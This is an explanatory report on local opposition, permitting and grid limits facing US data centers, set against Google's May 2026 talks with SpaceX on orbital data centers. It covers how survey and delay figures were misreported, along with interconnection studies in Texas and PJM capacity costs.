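# Local opposition, grid limits and Google's May 2026 talks on orbital data centers

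## What was reported in May 2026 and how a data center gets built

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data. The largest, built for artificial intelligence (AI), use as much electricity as a city. An orbital data center would do the same work on one or more satellites carrying solar-powered chips. On 12 May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was in talks with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, about launching such satellites. A Google spokesperson confirmed discussions "with SpaceX and others" the same day, according to *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher* (McLaughlin, 2026). Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, is a Google research project aimed at running the company's own AI chips in space.

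Coverage of the talks reported that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, and that up to half of the data centers planned for 2026 would open late or never. Together, these figures made it seem that Google was looking to orbit because building on the ground had become too hard. Both figures have a real source, but they were often mislabeled.

### Where the two figures came from

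The first is a Gallup result, although some coverage credited it to The Washington Post. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed building an AI data center in their local area. The Post reported on the poll, and sites such as HotHardware repeated the Post's account. The Washington Times (2026) dates Gallup's release to 13 May, one day after the Journal's story.

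The second figure comes from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy and infrastructure projects. Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to come online before the end of the year. "Half" is the top of that range. The forecast concerned delays. The firm was following 777 large projects at the time and had counted nine cancellations, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described most of the affected projects as delayed rather than cancelled. Counts of this kind need to distinguish delayed projects, which open later than planned, from blocked projects, which a public body has refused, and cancelled projects, which their developers have given up for good.

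By June the version people were repeating was that half of *American* capacity for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced it to a Bloomberg article of 1 April about the American industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register had published stronger versions of the claim. Knuhtsen and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast and so has an interest in the matter, but the sequence of articles they describe is easy to trace.

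*SpaceX, Google Eye Orbital Data Centers As Small-Town Resistance Grows* (Webb, 2026) is a fair example of the reporting that links local opposition to Google's talks. It was published on 13 May on an aggregation site that uses AI to help assemble its articles. Webb writes that "roughly half" of planned US projects face delay or cancellation, then moves straight to Silicon Valley "abandoning Earth-based facilities where communities can organize resistance". The article gives no source for the fraction and quotes nobody at Google giving local opposition as a reason. It also describes the talks as an existing "partnership" with SpaceX, but Google is building its prototype satellites with a different company, Planet Labs.

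The Journal's reporters made no such connection. Their article, which To Vima republished, mentions neither the poll nor the estimate. In one sentence, they write that many industry leaders see orbital computing as an answer to the limits of data centers on Earth, which need "swaths of land and power". That sentence does not mention residents or attribute the view to Google in particular.

### From a plot of land to a running site

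The motive may still be real. Building data centers on the ground is slow, and many people can delay it further. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) states, "No single agency approves a data center," and the same is true across most of the United States. The steps below overlap in practice, so the total time is not the sum of their durations.

**Land.** When developers choose a site, access to the grid matters as much as the land itself. Plots near existing transmission lines and substations get power sooner, according to *Data Center Requests*, the guidance that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, gives to prospective customers. If the land lies outside the city that will serve it, the city may first have to annex it. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, annexation takes up to five months and dividing the land into legal plots takes another three to five,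 according to estimates in Data Center Knowledge. The owner can refuse to sell, and the city can refuse to annex. Developers often walk away themselves, because they commonly announce several projects in parallel and wait to see which one clears local rules and secures power first, Latitude Media reported.

**Rezoning and permits.** If local rules already allow a data center on the land "by right", officials only check the plans against existing standards, usually without a hearing. Otherwise, the developer needs the local government to rezone the land, which changes what may be built there and requires a public hearing and a vote. In Cheyenne, a rezoning takes about three months and a site plan review takes between ten days and six weeks.

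Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has ended by-right building of data centers in most cases, though some parcels keep their older zoning. Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia’s Data Center Boom* reports that Amazon bought 122 acres in the county for $427 million in 2026 and is seeking by-right approval for four buildings. For sites of 100 megawatts (MW) or more that need a rezoning or a special permit, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) obliges the locality to require a study of noise and other issues before approving the project.

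Residents have the most direct say at this stage. A council or county board can reject a project, and opponents can challenge an approval in court. Sometimes developers withdraw before a vote, as those of a $1 billion data center in Michigan did in December 2025 after months of protest. The township then adopted a six-month moratorium on new proposals. The governors of New York and Texas have also ordered pauses. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from a contractors' trade association, lists these pauses among the risks to projects.

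A data center may need other permits at the same time. Its emergency diesel or gas generators can require an air permit. In Utah, a draft air permit must stay open for public comment for at least 30 days, and if the state asks for measurements of the local air before construction, collecting them can add about a year. People interviewed for ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction* said that permitting generally takes months rather than weeks.

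An agency with no authority over a data center can also delay it. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus in New Mexico that would run on gas from a new pipeline. In March 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

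**The grid study.** Meanwhile, the developer asks the local utility for a connection. The process of getting permission and equipment to join the grid is called interconnection, and a customer big enough to need its own study is called a "large load". At Dominion Energy, the customer submits a site plan, a letter stating how much power it wants, and a schedule of how its demand will grow. Engineers then draw up short-term and long-term plans for supplying the power. Below 50 MW, the existing local lines are often enough, and connection typically takes one to two years from the first conversation. Above 50 MW, the utility will most likely have to extend its transmission lines and build a substation, which requires rights of way, permits and sometimes a filing with the state regulator.

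The industry measures this wait as "time to power", which runs from the developer's first request to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites a national average of four years from the property firm JLL, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. In northern Virginia, a 100 MW connection takes seven years. CBRE, another property firm, says two to four years is common in the core US markets, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*. Utilities also have to process requests for projects that may never be built, known as speculative or phantom load, which adds to the wait. At this stage, an offer of power in seven years is usually enough to stop a project, even if the utility never refuses the request.

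**The power contract.** The study leads to a contract that fixes how much power the utility will supply and when. Negotiation and approval are counted in the time to power, so they rarely appear as a separate figure. In Utah, the Public Service Commission reviews certain contracts for customers expecting to reach 100 MW within five years, and it can delay them. The review is public, but the law does not require a comment period for each project, so residents who attended the rezoning hearing may have no formal part in this decision.

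**Transformers and switchgear.** Transmission lines carry electricity at a much higher voltage than computers can use. Transformers step the voltage down, and switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers) controls the current and cuts it off when something fails. Lovely says large transformers from most manufacturers take two to four years to arrive, and Dominion says industry-wide shortages drive its current timelines. Officials and neighbours have no veto over this step, but a manufacturer's backlog can delay a site that has every permit it needs.

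Estimates of how long a data center takes to build vary because they use different start and end points. Lovely puts the building's shell alone at 18 to 24 months in most US markets, while Sightline Climate assumes 12 to 18 months for typical construction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest sites by satellite, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

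Building the shell is often the quick part. At a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 MW in four months. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and the slow installation of cooling equipment stretched the job to ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast for the industry. A project is hard to stop by this stage, but lenders can still pull out, a court can overturn an earlier approval, and inspectors can refuse to sign off.

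**Switching on.** Once the roof is finished, crews fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and longer if satellite images show no cooling or power equipment. Building and fire authorities must give final approval before anyone can occupy the site, and the utility must supply power. Power usually arrives in stages, with a temporary supply running the first computers while the permanent lines are built. If the utility is late, the owner has a finished building that can't operate. Lovely tells contractors to weigh this risk before they agree to a fast schedule.

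The whole sequence, from land purchase to delivery, can take more than four years. A data center that misses its 2026 date is therefore late mostly because of conditions and decisions in earlier years, and the town-hall fights of spring 2026 mainly affect sites meant for 2028 and after. Knuhtsen and colleagues similarly write that nearly all the proposals residents have defeated were at an early stage, with no equipment on order and no opening planned for 2026.

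### How much electricity a gigawatt is

Planners describe data centers by their power, the rate at which they draw electricity. The largest are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. According to Quartz (2026), Epoch AI expected five data centers of that size to come online in 2026, each under a different hyperscaler, the industry's word for the few companies that build on the largest scale.

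Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 GW site running at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Axios equates one gigawatt with about a million American homes, which works out to a steady draw of one kilowatt per home, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year.

Power and energy cause different problems. If the same site ran at 70% of full load on average, it would use about 6,130 gigawatt-hours a year, and its electricity bill would fall in proportion. The utility would still have to build lines and transformers for the full gigawatt, because the site might draw it at any moment. Interconnection queues are queues for power, so a country can have them even if it produces plenty of energy over a year.

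### Push and pull

Quartz presented orbit as the "fix" that technology companies were seeking for the backlash against data centers. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) quoted a fuller account that JLL gave in June 2026: "Terrestrial constraints pushing compute beyond Earth's atmosphere, and orbital economics pulling it upward." The constraints include local opposition and grid limits. The economic appeal comes from unimpeded sunlight and the hope of cheap launches, and could interest even a company that had no trouble on the ground.

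Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, three months before Sightline's range came out and six months before Gallup's poll did, so neither number can have prompted the project. But the pressures behind those numbers are older and could have prompted it.

It is still unclear whether local opposition and grid limits caused Google's interest in orbit and, separately, whether computing there could ease either of them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fox News that the company would begin with "tiny racks of machines" and that orbit might look like a more normal place for data centers in "a decade or so". JLL thinks space is better suited to training AI models than to answering users' queries, which would leave much of the work on Earth.

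## How residents began to stop data centers, 2023 to April 2026

From 2023 onward, residents in the United States pressured the officials who approve rezonings often enough that developers began to abandon data center sites. Residents cannot veto a data center themselves, but only a few officials have to approve a rezoning. The first national count of this opposition, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists at least 142 activist groups in 24 states by March 2025.

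### The means residents have

A campaign usually starts with a single proposal. Residents petition, write to officials and attend the rezoning hearing in large numbers. These groups have little money, but Data Center Watch notes that their members tend to have influence over local officials. Opposition comes from both parties. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed a large project in their district, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. The Republicans often objected to tax breaks and strain on the grid, while the Democrats tended to stress the environment.

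Projects that draw packed hearings often end without a formal refusal. Of the six projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked up to March 2025, four ended because the developer withdrew. A developer who expects to lose has good reason to withdraw before the vote, because a refusal can bar a new application for longer than a withdrawal does. Withdrawals are not always final. In May 2025, Surge Development dropped its request to rezone land for a 775-acre complex in Indiana, but Indianapolis Business Journal's *Developer withdraws plans for massive Hancock County data center* (2025) described the plan as dead only "for now".

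A moratorium stops proposals before they reach a hearing. In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted unanimously to stop accepting applications to build or expand data centers for one year, KCUR (2025) reported. All ten members sponsored the measure. Peculiar, a smaller Missouri city, had gone further in October 2024, when it moved to take data centers out of its zoning ordinance, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal.

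Lawsuits cost more, so they usually come from established organizations with staff and donors. In Warrenton, Virginia, the group Citizens for Fauquier County brought several suits over an Amazon data center, and a court order in one of them delayed the project for at least a year. The largest case concerned the Prince William Digital Gateway, a 2,100-acre complex planned beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia. A judge dismissed one suit against it in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. The plan ended in July 2026, when the developer QTS dropped its own appeal to the state's supreme court, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026).

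Residents have also voted out officials who supported data centers. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port authority officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month. In Warrenton, every council member who had backed Amazon's data center plan and faced re-election from 2023 onward lost, the last in November 2024.

Protest alone may not stop a developer that already has approval, and residents may have to go to court, as opponents of the Digital Gateway did after the county approved its rezoning. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, after months of protest over a revised plan, the developers returned to a 1.5-million-square-foot version that the township had approved in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Developers revert to 1.5M-square-foot data center proposal in Chesco* (2026). States can also take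 decisions away from towns. Hilliard, Ohio, could not review a fuel cell system for an Amazon data center because a state board had sole authority over it, according to the city's *State law overrides local review for AWS fuel cell system in Hilliard*.

### Franklin Township, Indianapolis

Google's best-documented defeat began in 2024, when a Delaware company called Deep Meadow Ventures asked to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township, on the southeast side of Indianapolis. The company did not disclose its owner, and the area's councilor, Michael-Paul Hart, had signed a nondisclosure agreement that barred him from doing so. At the first public hearing, he opposed the project in a statement that an attorney had to review first, according to WFYI's *Despite community pushback, hearing examiner recommends approval for Indianapolis data center*. The hearing examiner, an official who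 advises the city on rezonings, recommended approval anyway.

The Metropolitan Development Commission then voted 8 to 1 for the rezoning on 20 August 2025. According to Mirror Indy (2025), the applicant's lawyer, Joseph Calderon, announced at that meeting that Google had created Deep Meadow Ventures. City staff also recommended a ten-year property tax cut.

Under the city's rules, to overturn the commission's decision, the residents' group Protect Franklin Township needed Hart to call the case up to the full City-County Council and at least 15 of the council's 25 members to vote its way. The group's members argued that the site would drain or contaminate local water, raise electricity bills and bring few jobs. The project would have needed two to three million gallons of water a day, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025).

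On 8 September the council agreed to hold a final hearing. The city required the two sides to try mediation, but they talked for 90 minutes without reaching agreement. Brittany York, one of the group's leaders, told Mirror Indy that Google's lawyers wanted the project to work but would not make the major changes it needed. Democrats on the council joined Republicans in opposing the plan, and before the hearing Mirror Indy counted 16 members against it, one more than the residents needed.

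Hundreds of people came to the hearing on 22 September, filling the chamber and two overflow rooms, and some chanted "We won't pay Google's bills", according to WRTV. Calderon withdrew the request at the podium before the council could vote.

Google gave no reason for withdrawing at the time. It most likely withdrew because it was about to lose. The organizer Andrew Filler told supporters afterwards that a rejection would have barred any new rezoning request for the land for a year, while a withdrawal barred one for only three months. He thought it very likely that Google or someone else would try again.

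Indianapolis remained open to data centers after the win. Two Republican councilors had said the week before that they would consider one in their own districts, and in March 2026 the same commission approved a $4 billion project in Decatur Township after months of similar protest, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026). Franklin Township residents had also lost at the commission, but won because they persuaded the council.

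### Google's other refused or withdrawn sites

Google had at least three other setbacks before May 2026, and residents were not behind all of them.

Google received its first permits for a $200 million data center in Santiago, Chile, in 2020. Residents objected that it would take drinking water for cooling during a drought. After a court dispute, Google disclosed that the site would use 7.6 million liters a day. In February 2024 a court ordered the company to revise its application to account for climate change, according to Mendoza (2024). That September Google halted the project and said it would restart the permit process with a cooling system that used less water, PBS reported.

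South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for a third phase of its data center campus in August 2024. It cited "insufficient capacity in the electricity network" and too little renewable power on the site (The Irish Times, 2024). Google appealed, according to RTÉ's *Google Ireland lodges planning appeal to An Bord Pleanála*.

The third was St. Charles, where the moratorium followed a fight over a 440-acre data center proposal. The developer, CRG Cumulus, withdrew the proposal in August 2025, as KBIA's *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans* (2025) describes. Residents had complained about possible water contamination and about the developer's refusal to name the company that would use the building. The following month, KCUR linked the project to Google and found that two city officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. A lawyer for the unnamed user defended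 the secrecy by citing "hypercompetitive" conditions in the industry.

All of these setbacks came before Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, so they could in principle have contributed to it. The two American withdrawals came in the three months before the announcement, so they are unlikely to have prompted the research. Google was also still finding land. It was building in Fort Wayne, Indiana, when it left Franklin Township. In Hermantown, Minnesota, so many people came to an October 2025 hearing on a proposed data center that some could not get into the building. The project went ahead, and in March 2026 the local utility announced a deal to supply Google there, MPR News (2026) reported. Google has committed $15 billion to a site in Montgomery County, Missouri, according to the Missouri Governor's Office.

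### The Michigan withdrawal and the argument over jobs and taxes

Sightline Climate used a Michigan project as its example of how opposition reduces the number of planned data centers. The proposal covered 1,077 acres of mostly farmland in Howell Township, about 54 miles from Detroit, and a local official linked it to Meta. The developers promised 1,000 temporary construction jobs and said the $1 billion site would probably pay more tax than many of the county's largest taxpayers combined, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

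Residents were more worried about water and electricity costs. In September 2025 the township had to move a hearing to the local high school to fit everyone, and its planning commission voted against the rezoning that night, WXYZ (2025) reported. The township board still had the final say, but the developers withdrew in December. The township's six-month moratorium gave it time to update its zoning rules.

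Olivia Wang, who co-wrote Sightline's research, told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition". The Howell project is an example, but it had no zoning approval yet, so its withdrawal mainly affects the supply of later sites, not the data centers due in 2026.

Developers elsewhere make the same case on jobs and taxes, which the Indianapolis documents allow to be checked more closely. Google's first building there would have cost about $314 million and created at least 50 jobs over five years, each paying $100,000 or more. The Metropolitan Development Commission of Marion County's *Preliminary Economic Revitalization Area Resolution* (2025) proposed halving the building's property tax for ten years, which would have saved Google about $2.7 million. In return, Google promised to pay at least $1 million a year in property tax for 40 years, nearly twice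 what city staff expected the first building to owe each year once the tax cut ended.

So the city would have gained revenue from farmland that produced little. Hart objected that other employers offered more, citing two manufacturers that had together brought 500 jobs on a fraction of the land, with shorter tax cuts. According to *What's next?* (Filler, 2025), Google also wanted a 40-year exemption from personal property tax, which applies to equipment such as servers. The resolution does not give a dollar value for that exemption, although servers and other equipment make up much of the value of an AI data center.

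Construction jobs are the stronger part of the developers' case. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer of a campus for the Stargate project expected more than 2,500 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. It also estimated that the township's property tax revenue would rise from about $754,000 to nearly $3 million a year by 2028. Officials said most of the money would pass through the state's school funding formula rather than go directly to local schools, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*.

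The township later approved a tax break worth just under $20 million a year, after the developer sued and obtained a court order, Bridge Michigan reported. The developer had asked for one worth $147 million. Claims about tax revenue therefore mean little until the size of the tax break is known. In Indianapolis, city staff wrote that a project like Google's would not be economically feasible without a tax break.

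The industry has also responded to the complaint about household bills. In S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026), Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, said the industry supports paying its full cost of service for electricity.

### What Data Center Watch counted

Most national figures on local opposition come from Data Center Watch. The AI security firm 10a Labs runs it and sells detailed versions of its reports to readers who want to assess political risk. Its staff search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for projects that have met organized opposition.

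In the tracker, a project is "blocked" if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The dollar figures are the investments developers announced.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
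| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |

The periods overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both values for 2025 without explaining the difference. The second quarter accounts for more than 60% of either value, so the dollar value did not rise steadily. The group counts for the end of 2025 and for March 2026 come from Fortune (2026). Some of the growth in the number of groups may reflect a wider search, since the first report examined only 28 states and the latest found groups in 49.

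According to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, 66% of the protested projects it tracked that quarter were blocked or delayed. The figure excludes projects that drew no protests, so it doesn't show how often data centers in general are blocked or delayed.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports more disrupted projects than in any earlier quarter. It also counts more than 300 data center bills filed in state legislatures in the first six weeks of the year, and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. The report came out in June 2026, a month after news of Google's launch talks.

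News coverage often treats these sums as money that companies lost. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) used "successfully blocked" in its headline but the correct "blocked or delayed" in its text. Bove's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026) compared the $130 billion with the "total losses" from blocked projects in 2025.

The first report names every project in its $64 billion total. Only $18 billion of that was blocked, including $14 billion for a single plan by the developer Tract in Arizona. Three months after withdrawing that plan, Tract announced a similar project nearby with the local mayor's support. Under the tracker's rules, the second plan is a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. Excluding the withdrawn plan, the blocked total is about $4 billion.

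The other $46 billion was delayed, and some of those projects already had approval. A data center in Santa Clara, California, counted as delayed because its permit came five months late. In Powhatan County, Virginia, officials had approved a $3 billion campus by three votes to two. But more than half of the delayed total, $24.7 billion, was for the Digital Gateway, which its developers never built.

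Later totals are harder to check because the free summaries do not list the projects. For the second quarter of 2025, techyes' *Ai data center opposition* reports $24.2 billion in projects blocked and $73.7 billion delayed, so projects worth about three quarters of the total could still go ahead. Announced values also change. The Saline Township campus rose from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, and one project of that size can change a quarterly total by a third.

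Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays entirely on residents "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because power supply, regulation and the market also hold projects up. The number of affected projects is a better guide than their dollar value, and it rose sharply, from 16 in more than two years to at least 75 in three months.

### Maine's moratorium

Maine's LD 307 came closer to becoming law than any other statewide moratorium proposed in early 2026. The bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027. Its sponsor, Democratic representative Melanie Sachs, wanted to give the state time to write rules before the industry arrived. The legislature passed the bill on 14 April 2026 and was the first in the country to pass such a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers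 Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April. She agreed that a moratorium was appropriate, given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she objected that the bill did not exempt a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, a town that had struggled to replace the lost jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). The argument about jobs, which had failed in Howell and Franklin Township, decided the outcome in Maine. On the same day, Mills signed a different bill that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

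Overriding the veto required two-thirds of both chambers. On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the 92 needed with 137 members voting (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Data Center Watch wrote that Maine came "within one House vote" of a ban, which is wrong if it means one member's vote. The vote mostly followed party lines, with Democrats for the override and Republicans against, and the legislature adjourned the next day, according to Industrial Info Resources.

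## Why new data centers wait for electricity, 2024 to 2026

A developer that wins its rezoning vote still has to get electricity, and the wait for a connection usually outlasts the zoning fight. Developers and reporters usually blame "power constraints", a phrase that covers four problems: too few power plants for the busiest hours of the year, too few lines to carry power to the site, too little equipment, and a backlog of grid studies.

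### Four separate shortages

Grid operators need enough power plants to cover the highest demand of the year, which typically lasts a few hours during a heat wave or a cold spell. Homes draw far more power at those times than on average. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, equates 75 MW with 18,750 homes at peak hours (ERCOT, 2026). That is four kilowatts per home, compared with a year-round average of about one. Data centers run day and night, so most of their demand adds to the peak, even in a region with plenty of spare electricity in mild months such as April.

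This shortage is clearest in the territory of PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 67 million people in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and other eastern states. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced that the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, the first time the whole region had missed the requirement. PJM expects to run with reserves of 14.7%, below the 20% target reported by Utility Dive, though this does not make blackouts certain.

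Each transmission line can carry only so much power, so electricity may be plentiful in one place and unavailable a hundred miles away. Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, told Utility Dive that wholesale prices in northern Illinois fell below zero last winter because the power could not be sent elsewhere. Yet without a price cap, capacity in the same area would have cost $777 per megawatt-day in the July auction, compared with nearly $555 across PJM as a whole. New lines are slow to build. In Texas, ERCOT is assigning grid capacity for each year from 2028 to 2032 in its current study, so some data centers may wait until the early 2030s for their full supply.

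Equipment shortages affect the whole country because utilities and data center developers order from the same manufacturers. Gas turbines are scarce as well as transformers, which worsens the shortage of power plants. Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* (2026) lists the turbine shortage and development times of several years among the limits on new supply in Texas.

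The fourth shortage is of completed grid studies. It is most visible in Texas, where the grid operator has received far more requests than its procedures were designed to handle.

### How a grid study works

Engineers study a large load to find out whether the grid would still work with the new customer connected, even when part of the grid fails. Until 2026, transmission companies in Texas studied one project at a time, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). ERCOT is now the first American grid operator to study large loads in groups. Its first group, called Batch Zero, covers sites with a peak demand above 75 MW.

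To enter, most projects needed an earlier grid study and a "dynamic model", a computer simulation of how the site's equipment reacts to a disturbance within fractions of a second. Both were due by 10 July 2026. ERCOT also planned to require a sample of developers to show documents such as land agreements, contracts with the site's future users and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by its chief executive to a Texas Senate committee.

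ERCOT then sorts the projects into three groups. "Base load" projects keep the capacity set in earlier studies. "Studied load" projects have no settled capacity and must have financial security of $50,000 per megawatt in place, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. ERCOT excludes the rest, which must wait for a later batch.

Engineers start with a computer model of the Texas grid as planners expect it to look in 2032, with the new data centers added. They simulate "contingencies", such as the sudden loss of a line or a power plant, and record a violation if one failure would overload another line or push the voltage outside safe limits. Transmission companies then have 60 days to propose upgrades to fix the violations, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026).

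ERCOT then runs two kinds of test. A steady-state analysis looks at power flows and voltages after the grid has settled, while a stability screening covers the moments just after a failure. Stability is a particular concern with data centers because their protective equipment may disconnect them from the grid when the voltage dips. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that in June 2026 ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3.2 GW during one disturbance. Generators would suddenly be producing too much power, and the grid's frequency would rise. ERCOT has proposed that developers check their models against tests of the real hardware, which would add work to each application.

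The results are due by 9 April 2027. Each project will receive a megawatt allocation for each year and its share of the connection and upgrade costs. A project may get all the megawatts it requested, some of them, or none until a later batch. Developers then have until about June 2027 to commit money and prove that they control their land, and ERCOT plans to publish the final transmission plan that fall. Utilities still have to build the upgrades. A developer that missed the July 2026 deadline can apply for the next batch in summer 2027, about a year later.

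### The 474 gigawatts waiting in Texas

In July, Vegas presented ERCOT figures showing approximately 474 GW of large loads seeking a connection as of June 2026, about 90% of it for data centers. News reports often cite the same total for the Texas queue. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026), a note from the federal Energy Information Administration, reports that demand from Texas customers reached a record 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026. The queue is about 5.2 times that record. Many comparisons still use the previous record of 85.5 GW, from August 2023.

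In the 11 months to October 2025, the demand under study rose from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW, and 80 of the projects each expected to use more than 1 GW, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Very little of this demand has turned into working sites. The stages below come from a monthly report by ERCOT (2026), published when the total was 445.8 GW.

| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
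|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

To join the queue, a company only had to fill in an information form, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*. Matthew Boms, who runs an energy trade group in Texas, told Cobler that speculators were claiming places without doing the work needed to finance and build anything. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts also suspect hyperscalers of filing many requests at once.

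Requests like these delay serious projects because each study depends on assumptions about other projects nearby. Suppose a local line has room for 600 MW, and three developers each ask for 400 MW. Engineers find enough room for the first project. The first two together need 800 MW, so the second study includes a new line, and the third study relies on that result. If the first developer drops out, the second no longer needs the new line, and engineers have to redo both remaining studies. ERCOT found that new requests could also invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to expensive restudies. Its old process suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025.

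Phantom load also distorts long-term planning. In April 2026 ERCOT's preliminary forecast showed a peak of about 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW of it from large loads. ERCOT considers that forecast wrong. Planners who accepted it could leave customers paying for unused lines, but discounting it too heavily would leave real data centers without room on the grid. ERCOT considered reducing the forecast based on how many earlier projects had switched on, but instead recommended planning around the projects that qualify for Batch Zero.

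The entry requirements removed a large part of the queue. By 28 July, 315 projects totaling 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 47, totaling about 20 GW, had not sent a dynamic model. About 205 GW remained eligible, which is more than twice the state's record peak demand and far more than Texas can serve soon.

At least some of the demand is real. AEP Texas, a utility, had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier, and it requires customers to prove that they have land and money. If all of that load arrived, these customers would use 45% as much power as the whole ERCOT grid did at its record peak.

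### How grid costs reach household bills

Data center demand affects household bills most directly through PJM's capacity auctions. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity that power plants commit and pass the cost on to their customers. The price per megawatt-day (one megawatt available for one day) rose from $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the latest auction, it reached the maximum of $325.

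At that price, the 138,318 MW that PJM bought costs about $16.4 billion over 365 days. The charge is about $119 a year for each kilowatt of peak demand that a customer is responsible for, up from about $11 at the 2024 price. Actual bills differ because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of electricity. Households should see little change in June 2028 because most of the increase came in earlier auctions and the latest price is close to the previous one.

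PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction total to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, BTW Media reports. The monitor's president, Joe Bowring, said all customers in the region bear this cost, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. When extra demand raises the auction price, everyone who buys capacity pays more.

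Bowring's $6.3 billion figure covers data centers that developers plan to have running in 2028 and 2029. PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so households can pay more because of a data center that opens late or never opens.

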